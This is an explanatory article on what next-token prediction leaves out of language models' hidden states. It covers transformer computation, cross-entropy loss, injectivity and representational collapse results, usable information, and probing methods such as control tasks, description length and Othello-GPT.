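# What next-token prediction leaves out of a language model's representations, and how to detect it

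## How next-token prediction trains a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Developers train it mostly by next-token prediction. They run an enormous amount of existing writing through it and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives high probability to the token that came next at each point. To produce text, a program picks a likely next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

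Next-token prediction scores a model only on text, but much of what people now want from models concerns the situation the text is about. An assistant that helps run a chemical plant, for example, needs to represent whether a valve is open. Training rewards it for doing so only as far as the valve's state changes the probability of some word. To find out what the model retains about the valve, a researcher has to examine the vectors it computes while producing its answer.

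### One sentence through a transformer

A language model receives the sentence "The valve is shut" as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word or a long number may take several. This example assumes that each word is one token.

Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding, which the model looks up. The four embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. The usual design for these layers is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. The vector that the model computes at one position and one layer is a hidden state. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless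 Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the computation in three lines. With x_i for the token at position i, r(i, k) for the hidden state there after layer k, and K layers in all, they come to this:

- r(i, 0) = the embedding of x_i
- r(i, k) = layer k applied to r(1, k−1), …, r(i, k−1)
- probabilities for the token after x_i = the output layer applied to r(i, K)

In the second line, the words start to affect one another. The hidden state at "is" depends on what the previous layer computed at "The", "valve" and "is" itself, but never on "shut", which comes after it.

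Within each layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each hidden state. For the position "is", it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position up to and including "is". This gives one score per position, and the layer converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. If the weights are 0.1 on "The", 0.7 on "valve" and 0.2 on "is", most of the information comes from "valve". Real layers run many of these operations in parallel, then process each position separately through a small feed-forward network.

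After the last layer, the output layer turns the hidden state at "is" into a probability for each vocabulary entry, perhaps 0.3 for "open", 0.1 for "shut", and the remainder spread over everything else. Together, the hidden states are the model's representation of the input. Researchers examine this representation with a probe, a small model they train to predict a chosen property from hidden states. A probe's success needs separate checks before it proves much.

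### The loss

Training needs a single number for how badly the model predicted. That number is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here T is the number of tokens to predict, x_t is the actual token at position t, and x_<t is all the tokens before it. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "valve" after "The", 0.5 to "is" after "The valve", and 0.1 to "shut" after "The valve is" (invented numbers). The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.91, 0.69 and 2.30. Their sum is about 6.91, and dividing by T = 3 gives about 2.30.

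Perplexity, e raised to the power L, expresses the same quantity on a scale that is easier to interpret. Here it is 10, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean the model was certain and correct at every step, which is impossible with ordinary text because nobody could know that the second word would be "valve".

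In a lecture at Linköping University, Heintz (2026) derives the formula from the idea that a good model assigns high probability to the training data. The probability of a whole corpus is a product of many numbers no larger than 1, so he takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flips the sign to get a loss to minimise. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent then works out how the loss would change with a slight change in each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the corpus.

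In principle, a model can learn the probabilities of whole texts by predicting only the next token. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text equals the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that had every one of those exactly right would also have the right probabilities for whole paragraphs, including their endings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the chain rule to connect language models with agents.

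A more serious limitation is that every token counts for 1/T of the loss, whatever it is about. If the model halves the probability it gives to "shut", the sum goes up by 0.69, the same as if it had halved the probability of "is". The formula has no term for the consequences of an error, such as a person mistaking a shut valve for an open one.

During training, the model always predicts from the true prefix. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) define this as teacher forcing, in which the trainer ignores the model's own guess and supplies the correct history before the next step. If the training text reads "The valve is shut", the model's next prediction starts from those words even if it strongly favoured "open" over "shut". This makes training efficient because the model can process all positions of a text in one pass. A deployed model predicts from its own output, so if it writes "open",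 everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

### How later tokens shape earlier hidden states

The model uses the hidden state at "valve" directly to predict "is". Attention at the next position also uses that state to predict "shut", so the loss on "shut" depends on it too. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the weights that produced the state to reduce both losses, which is a reason to expect the state to contain more than what helps to predict "is".

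Rofin and colleagues make this exact. For any one hidden state, such as the one at "valve" after some layer, they split the gradient (the list of slopes that determines which way gradient descent moves each weight) into three parts that add up to the whole. The direct part runs through this hidden state to the prediction of the next token. The pre-cached part runs through it, by way of attention, to predictions further on. The shared part does not run through this hidden state but can still affect it, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned at one position will tend to happen at others too.

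*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term "pre-caching" for one explanation of how hidden states come to hold information that is useful for later tokens. The other explanation, which the paper calls "breadcrumbs", is that the features that best serve the present prediction may be the same ones that serve later predictions. To distinguish between the two, Wu et al. trained models with the gradients to past positions blocked, which they called myopic training. They found clear evidence of pre-caching on a synthetic task designed to test for it. On ordinary language the results looked more like breadcrumbs, though pre-caching increased with model size.

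One toy task in Rofin and colleagues' paper shows why the blocked gradients can matter so much. The first half of each sequence consists of random tokens. The second half consists of tokens drawn from those that most often followed the token "A" in the first half. A two-layer transformer can solve this task if its first layer marks every position that comes right after an "A" and its second layer attends to the marked positions. In the first half, the marks don't help predict the next token, because that token is random. With the pre-cached gradients blocked, the models never learned the task.

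In the same study, tiny models trained normally on simple children's stories reached a loss of 2.53, while those trained myopically reached only 3.29. These losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 13 and 27, if they use natural logarithms, as is usual. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both. So the models could learn simple syntax from the direct signal, but they needed something more to predict the stories well.

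This conflicts with the breadcrumbs result less than it first seems to. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with downloadable weights, Rofin and colleagues looked for features whose removal disturbed later predictions much more than the next one. Those features contributed less than others to a simple linear read-out of the tokens up to five places ahead. Preparing material for later attention therefore seems to be different from already encoding the later words. The preparation matters more here, because a fact about the valve could be worth storing long before any word depends on it. But unless some word eventually depends on that fact, or at least on the same computation at another position, the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient won't systematically train the model to store it there.

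### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is next-token prediction on a huge general corpus, and it produces a base model. Post-training is any later training used to turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoner.

The Olmo 3 family of models is a convenient example because its developers released the intermediate stages as well as the final weights. According to Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, the base models go through general pretraining, then "midtraining" on targeted data, then a phase that extends the length of text they can handle. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes, from the developers' side, the three post-training steps that follow. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good example answers, still by predicting tokens. Next, direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In the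 last step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them (by running code, for instance), and training makes outputs like those that passed more probable.

This last step rewards the whole answer, so a token matters through its effect on the outcome, and the model continues its own text instead of a prefix from real text. Findings about pretraining alone may therefore not hold for a finished commercial system. Most of the direct evidence on lost information comes from small or open-weight models, because outside researchers can train small models from scratch and inspect the internals of open-weight ones.

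### Does predicting text require a model of the world?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known proponent of the view that next-token prediction does not give a language model a world model. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. An agent with such a model can search for a sequence of actions that leads to the state it wants. He argues that a "pure LLM" does no such search. He grants that systems which generate many candidates and select among them do search, but he no longer counts them as pure. He also thinks text is the easy case because its vocabulary is finite. A network can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do the same usefully for every possible next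 frame of a video. At a lecture covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of the current systems that take actions can predict the outcomes. He offered this as a judgement, without a measurement, but describing a plant fluently and predicting what it will do are separate abilities, so a test of the first can miss a failure of the second.

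Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known statement of the opposite view in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that to predict the next token well enough, a model has to understand the reality that led someone to write it, because that reality produces the statistics of the text. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds that language is already a compressed record of human experience, including motives and regrets that cameras can't capture, and that a model trained on it can learn to simulate much of what it describes, though the paper still favors training on other kinds of data too. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, treats language models as a limited kind of world model: the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of a token, and the transition appends that token to the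 text. On its own, this claim is close to true by definition, and appending a word predicts little about a physical object such as a valve. Dubois argues more convincingly that LeCun confuses the interface with the representation. The model's inputs and outputs are tokens, but its hidden states may represent a richer state of affairs, and probes have found such a representation in models trained on board-game moves.

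Much of the disagreement is about what "well enough" means. To predict text perfectly in all circumstances, a model would need a belief state, which is a summary of the past sufficient for predicting the whole future. Real models predict imperfectly, and their loss is averaged over the text that people happened to write. Zhu is sympathetic to the idea that text prediction teaches a good deal about the world, but holds that it doesn't guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. Both camps could therefore be partly right, if models keep a great deal of world state but drop particular parts of it.

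Next-token prediction might leave three kinds of information out of a model's representations. The first is control-relevant state, the part of the world state on which the best action depends. A plant's log can read the same for pages whether an upstream valve is open or shut, even though an operator should do opposite things in the two cases. The second is rare events with serious consequences. The loss is an average over tokens, and an explosion may take up only a few hundred of them in a corpus where routine shifts take up millions. The third is exact numbers. If a gauge reads 148 and the model has kept only "about 150", nearly every sentence that follows is as easy to predict as before, and the error raises the loss only where the text repeats the figure or calculates with it.

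## Four ways information can be lost

Suppose a model reads a plant's log, an operator asks it whether the upstream valve is open, and it answers wrongly. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The log never gave the valve's position, directly or by implication.
- The log gave the position, but the model computes the same hidden state for a log with an open valve as for a log with a shut one.
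- The two hidden states differ, but no simple decoder can work out the valve's position from them.
- A simple decoder can work it out, but the model's answer doesn't depend on that part of the hidden state.

Researchers describe all four cases as lost information, so one paper's proof that language models lose no information and another's measurement of how much they lose can both be correct.

### Facts the text never contained

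A hidden state is a function of the text and the model's weights, so it can't hold more information about this particular valve than the text does. Write I(A; B) for the mutual information between A and B, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about A, in bits, from learning B. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(valve; hidden state) ≤ I(valve; text)

If the log is the same whether the valve is open or shut, both sides are zero. The model may have learned in training that operators usually keep such valves shut overnight, so "shut" may be a good guess, but the model will make the same guess on a night when someone leaves the valve open.

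When a prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, no training objective could fix the problem, though adding a sensor reading to the prompt would. People who write test questions can easily mistake this for a failure of representation, because they usually know the answer and may not notice that the prompt leaves it open. Training corpora have a similar gap, known as reporting bias, because people tend not to write down what they take for granted.

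### Can two inputs produce the same hidden state?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model can keep different prompts distinct even though some of its operations merge continuous vectors. Attention replaces many vectors with a weighted average, and the normalisation steps between layers discard scale, so each of these operations sends many continuous inputs to one output. But with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, the possible prompts are a finite set of isolated points, and a function can merge large regions of a space while keeping those points apart.

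A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem concerns the function from a prompt to the final-layer hidden state at its last token, and it assumes:

- a standard transformer language model, with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length
- components that are all real-analytic, which means that near any point each one equals a convergent power series
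- initial weights drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian
- any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1

Under these assumptions, with probability one, no two prompts share a last-token hidden state.

The proof starts by fixing two prompts and treating the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. Exponentials, polynomials and the usual smooth activation functions are all real-analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions, so this distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where weights drawn at random from a density have probability zero of landing. For example, if a model has a single weight w and its hidden state is w for "open" and w² for "shut", the two states are equal only at w = 0 and w = 1, and a Gaussian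 draw has probability zero of landing on either value.

One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues set the weights so that the hidden state is that token's embedding plus a code for its position. If the last tokens match, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy what is there. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, so a freshly initialised model separates every pair with probability 1.

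Training could undo this if it moved many different starting weights onto the thin set where collisions happen. On the loss w²/2, for example, a gradient step of size 1 sends every w to 0. A smaller step only shrinks w, so different starting points stay different. The general argument uses the Jacobian determinant of the update, which measures how much a step stretches or squeezes a small volume of weight space. The determinant is also real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Outside that set, a step can bend or squeeze a region but can't reduce its volume to zero. The weights therefore still have a density after any finite number of steps, and they avoid the collisions with probability one.

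The theorem holds even for a network with random weights that has never seen any text, so it can't show that a model has learned anything. Injectivity means that the hidden state identifies the prompt, as a unique serial number identifies a log in a filing system. It leaves open whether the model has worked out anything about the valve.

### Collision tests and exact recovery

In the same paper, Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six families of trained models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, compared the hidden states of about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest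 hidden states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. The closest pairs they inspected by hand were near-duplicates, such as two copies of the same code that differed by a few blank lines at the end.

They then recovered prompts from hidden states with an algorithm called SIPIT, which requires the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of one layer. Since the state at the first position depends only on the first token, SIPIT tries candidate tokens there until one reproduces the observed state. It keeps that token, then repeats the search at each later position. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, could take a million trials this way, but SIPIT uses gradients to choose promising candidates first. On 100 such prompts it recovered every token, in 28 seconds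 on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the same problem in GPT-2. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more search steps and a longer list of candidate tokens. The errors were mostly common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. SIPIT recovered all of the prompts in their comparison, so the failures came from the search rather than missing information, which shows why failing to decode something is weak evidence that it isn't there.

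### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but points out that floating-point weights lie on a finite grid, where the measure-zero argument doesn't strictly apply. The proof also doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates, both common in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 modern models and found that all use real-analytic activation functions. However, some, such as Mixtral, also send each token to a few of several sub-networks, and this hard choice is not analytic.

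Von Strauss gives a simple condition for when rounding is safe. Let m be the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two prompts in a set, and let each state have d coordinates. Rounding every coordinate to a multiple of δ moves each by at most δ/2, so it moves a whole state by at most √d·δ/2. Two states can approach each other by at most twice that. They are certain to stay distinct if

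δ < m/√d

For example, if representations have 4,096 coordinates and the smallest distance between any two is 0.64, rounding with a step below 0.01 cannot cause a collision, though a coarser step might.

In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at ordinary precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but found a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights instead of the hidden states. Rounding the weights slightly changes the function the model computes but still allows finely graded outputs, whereas rounding the hidden states directly merges nearby outputs.

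The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone determines the whole prompt, but SIPIT needs the states at all positions to recover it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state to future work. For anyone who reads a model's state at a single position, "determines" may therefore mean only that an astronomically long search would find the prompt.

### Collapse and over-squashing

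A year before the injectivity proof, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a result in *Transformers need glasses!* that seems to contradict it. They compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If the influence of positional information fades with distance, the final hidden states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. The paper calls this representational collapse.

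The cause is averaging. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token, with a value of 0 for the digit "0" and 1 for the digit "1". For a 0 followed by nine 1s, the average is 0.900, and with a tenth 1 it is 0.909. For a 0 followed by 999 1s, it is 0.999, and one more 1 raises it by about a millionth. The last two averages still differ, as injectivity requires, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, stores both as exactly 1 because its spacing just below 1 is about 0.004.

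Barbero and colleagues gave the open-weight model Gemma 7B pairs of prompts that asked it to count the ones in a string, where one string was a digit longer than the other. At a length of about 50, the difference between the final states for the two prompts approached the limit of machine precision. Varying the digits delayed this collapse, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

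The two papers are compatible because the distance is never exactly zero but can become too small for the hardware to represent. The collision tests sampled ordinary text and code, which rarely contain hundreds of identical tokens in a row. A plant's log with pages of identical "normal" readings may be closer to that case than Wikipedia is, although the theorem covers only the repetition of a single token.

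Barbero and colleagues also bound how much the final state can change when one input token changes slightly. The bound adds up all the paths through the layers from that token to the last position, weighting each path by the product of its attention weights. In a five-token sequence with two layers, the first token has five paths to the last position and the fifth has only one, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. When many tokens must share the last position, the influence of some of them can become very small, which the paper calls over-squashing.

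This fits an experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5. When asked for the last digit of a long run of 1s ending in a 0, the model started to answer "one" at a length of about 300, but it did considerably better when the 0 came first. The bound treats the attention weights and the normalisation as constant. It is also only an upper limit, so it can show that a token has little influence but not that another has a lot. The Gemini results are two years old and are weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake.

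### Information that a simple decoder can't read

An encrypted message contains its plain text in full, and someone without the key learns nothing from it. Mutual information treats the encrypted and plain versions as equally informative, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on the observer. Choose a family V of decoders, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information that X carries about Y is then

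I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

X is a hidden state and Y is the property to read from it, such as the valve's position. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss any decoder in V can reach given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a text raises its usable information. It also describes a version for single examples, which can be negative when a decoder would have predicted better without its input.

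Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The valve is open when exactly one of them is 1, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of a and b. Without seeing the state, a decoder does best by giving each answer a probability of one half, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit.

The first decoder is a logistic probe, which predicts "open" with probability σ(w₁a + w₂b + c), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With all three parameters at zero, the probe outputs one half for every state, and its loss is 1 bit. The slope of the loss in w₁ is the average of (½ − y)·a, where y is 1 for an open valve and 0 for a shut one. This average is zero because y is 1 exactly half the time whether a is 0 or 1. The slopes in w₂ and c are zero for the same reason. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so the loss is at its minimum where all slopes are zero, and no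 logistic probe can have a loss below 1 bit. The usable information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A probe with one hidden layer can first compute h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1):

| a | b | valve | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | open | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | open | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | shut | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the answer. A logistic output on it can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero with larger weights, so this family of probes extracts 1 bit from the same hidden states.

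If a later layer computes h₁ − 2h₂ and stores the result in a separate coordinate, a logistic probe on that layer also extracts the full bit. The layer has created no new information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains why this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which limits only total information: processing can make existing information easier to use. In the terms of *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), the earlier layer has high total information about the valve but low usable information.

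Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from the injectivity theorem that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. That is correct for anything the prompt determines, given enough numerical precision. But if the decoder may be any function, every fact that follows from the prompt can be decoded from every hidden state that identifies the prompt, even in an untrained network. The claim that a model represents the valve is therefore interesting only if the decoder is limited. The limit is partly a matter of choice, since a powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state, and experimenters need controls to tell these apart.

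### How a model can be lossless and lossy at once

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe pretraining as lossy compression, much as an MP3 file drops the frequencies that people can't hear. Their framework is the information bottleneck. Let X now be the text before and including a position, Y the text after it, and Z the hidden state there. An ideal compression minimises

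I(X; Z) − β·I(Y; Z)

The first term measures how much information the state keeps about the past, and the second measures how much information it contains about the future. The number β sets the weight of the second term. At β = 0, the best choice is to map every past to a single state. As β grows without limit, the best state keeps everything that helps predict the future.

Since Z gets information about the future only through the past, I(Y; Z) can't exceed I(X; Z). Conklin and colleagues use the line I(Y; Z) = I(X; Z) as the bound, and the ratio I(Y; Z)/I(X; Z) to score how close a model comes to it. A score of 1 would mean that every bit Z retains about the past is also informative about the future. The true bound can be stricter than this line, but they could compute it numerically only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens.

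To estimate the two quantities, they ran 10,000 web texts through a model and scaled each hidden state to length 1, which leaves only its direction. They then drew 100 random reference directions and, for each state, divided a total weight of 1 among them, giving more to the directions closest to the state's own. Averaging these weights over all states gives a distribution over the 100 directions. The entropy of this distribution measures how widely the states are spread. They repeated the calculation for states that share a label and took the difference in entropy as the mutual information. For X, the label was the current token, or the last two, three or four tokens. For Y, it was the same number of tokens that followed. In "The valve is shut", the state at "is" has the two-token X label "valve is".

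For OLMo2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, the estimates moved in two phases. At first the states gained information about the following text. Then, as the loss levelled off, they lost information about the preceding text and moved slowly towards the bound. The 32B model did the same. The 1B model went through the first phase and then drifted slowly away from the bound. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because in the Pythia family the 1.4B model went through both phases, while the 6.9B model's representations were still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suspect that the larger Pythia model had seen too little data.

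Finished open-weight models from several families clustered near the same part of the bound. Across 47 of them, the score correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (r = 0.52), but not with performance on a test of following precise instructions. These models differ in many ways, and nobody changed how compressed a model was to see whether its performance changed too.

The second phase is consistent with the injectivity theorem only if it describes a fall in the information the estimator can register, not in the mutual information between the hidden state and the text. If different texts always give different states, the hidden state determines the text at every stage of training, so their mutual information can't fall. Nikolaou and colleagues make a similar objection to accounts of learning as compression. The estimator's distribution over 100 directions has at most log₂ 100,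 or about 6.6 bits, of entropy, while identifying one of 100,000 equally likely tokens takes 16.6 bits. The highest value that Conklin and colleagues report for any open-weight model's information about the current token is 15% of the maximum, or about 1 bit. Yet SIPIT identifies the exact token from hidden states of the same kind, given the tokens before it.

The estimator therefore measures which inputs a model maps to states that point in broadly similar directions. Two logs that differ only in the word "open" or "shut" may have states that are 0.6 apart but point almost the same way. A program that compares exact values can easily distinguish these states, while one that compares directions against 100 landmarks would treat them as almost identical. This is consistent with a small experiment on the 12 layers of GPT-2, in which Nikolaou and colleagues found that layers whose states varied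 along fewer independent directions, and so looked more compressed, tended to keep their closest states further apart.

The labels matter as much as the coarse directions, because a label of at most four tokens can't show whether the state retains a valve position from two pages earlier. The "future" is also at most the next four tokens. A model could score close to 1 whether it had lost the valve position or kept it in a form the estimate doesn't detect. Conklin and colleagues' result is good evidence that pretraining organises hidden states around nearby text, but it isn't direct evidence that a particular fact about the world has been lost.

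### Information the model doesn't use

Even a fact that a logistic probe can recover perfectly may have no effect on the model's answer. Suppose one coordinate of the final hidden state is 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is shut, and the output layer gives that coordinate a weight of zero for every word. A probe can recover the valve's state exactly, but flipping the coordinate would leave every word's probability unchanged.

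Nikolaou and colleagues tested a similar case. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete the sentence about the quick brown fox that jumps over the lazy dog. The predicted next word was always "dog", but in Llama 3.1 8B the final hidden states were still at least 6.2 apart, so each retained information about its passage that didn't affect the chosen word. That information may still be useful, because earlier layers may have pre-cached it for later predictions.

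When a model fails to use information it still has, its output can look the same as if the information had been lost. Gemini 1.5 gave the wrong last digit for a long run of 1s ending in a 0, but Barbero and colleagues found that its answers improved significantly when the prompt hinted that the digit might not be a 1. The hint didn't reveal the digit, so on those prompts the model must still have had access to it. The hint could have directed attention to a token that the model had encoded but was otherwise passing over, or it could have kept apart hidden states that would otherwise have become too close. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would have to read the digit from the model's internal states with and without the hint, and then alter those states to see whether the answer changed.

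## Reading hidden states with probes

A probing experiment needs texts for which the experimenter already knows the answer. For the valve, a researcher could run a simulated plant many times, save the log of each run, and record separately whether the valve was open at the end. The experiment then has five steps:

1. Label each log with the valve's final position, taken from the simulator. Discard any log that doesn't determine the position.
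2. Run the model on each log without changing its weights, and save the hidden state at every layer for a chosen position, such as the last token.
3. For each layer, train a probe, such as a logistic one, to predict the label from the saved states.
4. Test the probe on logs it hasn't seen, preferably with different wording and different valves.
5. Compare its score with what a probe could reach without anything the model has learned.

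Because hidden states never depend on later tokens, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, probe the last one.

Their work also shows why the fourth step requires different wording. One of their 113 datasets tests whether a probe can tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing. The machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A single feature responding mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Held-out examples from the same dataset contain the same shortcut, so only texts from another source would expose it.

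### Baselines

The simplest baseline is to guess the most common label every time. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a probe for names of people, places and similar entities was right for 93.5% of tokens, only 7.4 percentage points above this baseline's 86.1%.

A second baseline is the same probe trained on the raw input, such as word counts or the embeddings of single words. If the last line of every log contains "valve open" or "valve shut", this probe will do as well as one trained on the hidden states, and the experiment gives no evidence about what the model computed.

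The third is a probe on an untrained copy of the model. Even a network with random weights produces different hidden states for different prompts and mixes information from neighbouring words, so a probe can often score well on it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measured both effects on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks instead of transformers. A probe for parts of speech scored 91.3% on the embeddings of single words. On the layers above, it scored 95.7% with random weights and 97.8% with trained weights, so training those layers added only about two points.

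### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this by training the probe on meaningless labels. For parts of speech, they assign each distinct word a random tag and keep it the same in every sentence, so "valve" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

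Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8% on the same tasks, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy could easily be due to memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy (to 97.2%) and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably help.

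Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

In the valve experiment, a comparable control would give each valve a random, fixed label. A probe that learned these labels easily could also have learned which valves are usually shut, so it might score well without using the events in the log.

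*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best solution to one is pure memorisation, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain random labels. This objection is sound, because a hidden state that identifies a word also determines its random tag. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that the probe learned the task itself, but it doesn't prove it.

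### Description length

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Suppose Alice has both the states and the labels, and Bob has only the states. Alice sends the first block of labels with no help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

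L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their hidden states)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

In an invented example, 1,000 logs each have one of two possible labels. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode. If a probe trained on them gives every later label a probability of 0.9, each of the other 900 takes 0.15 bits, and the total is about 237 bits. With another representation, a probe might need 500 labels to do equally well, which would raise the total to about 576 bits even though the final probes are equally accurate. Description length thus measures how much data a probe needs, which usable information leaves out because it is calculated with the best decoder in the family.

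On the embeddings of single words, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send (their description length), while the real ones took 173. One layer up, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed for the probe's weights, gave similar results. Across ten probe designs on the embeddings, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight cases, and ranking them by description length gave the right order in all ten.

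### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

Controls guard against overinterpreting a successful probe, but a failed probe can be just as misleading, as researchers found with a small transformer trained on the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players placed discs. To know a disc's colour ten moves after it was placed, one has to work out all the flips in between.

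In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 squares, and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. A copy trained without all games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings still had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised transcripts can't explain the result.

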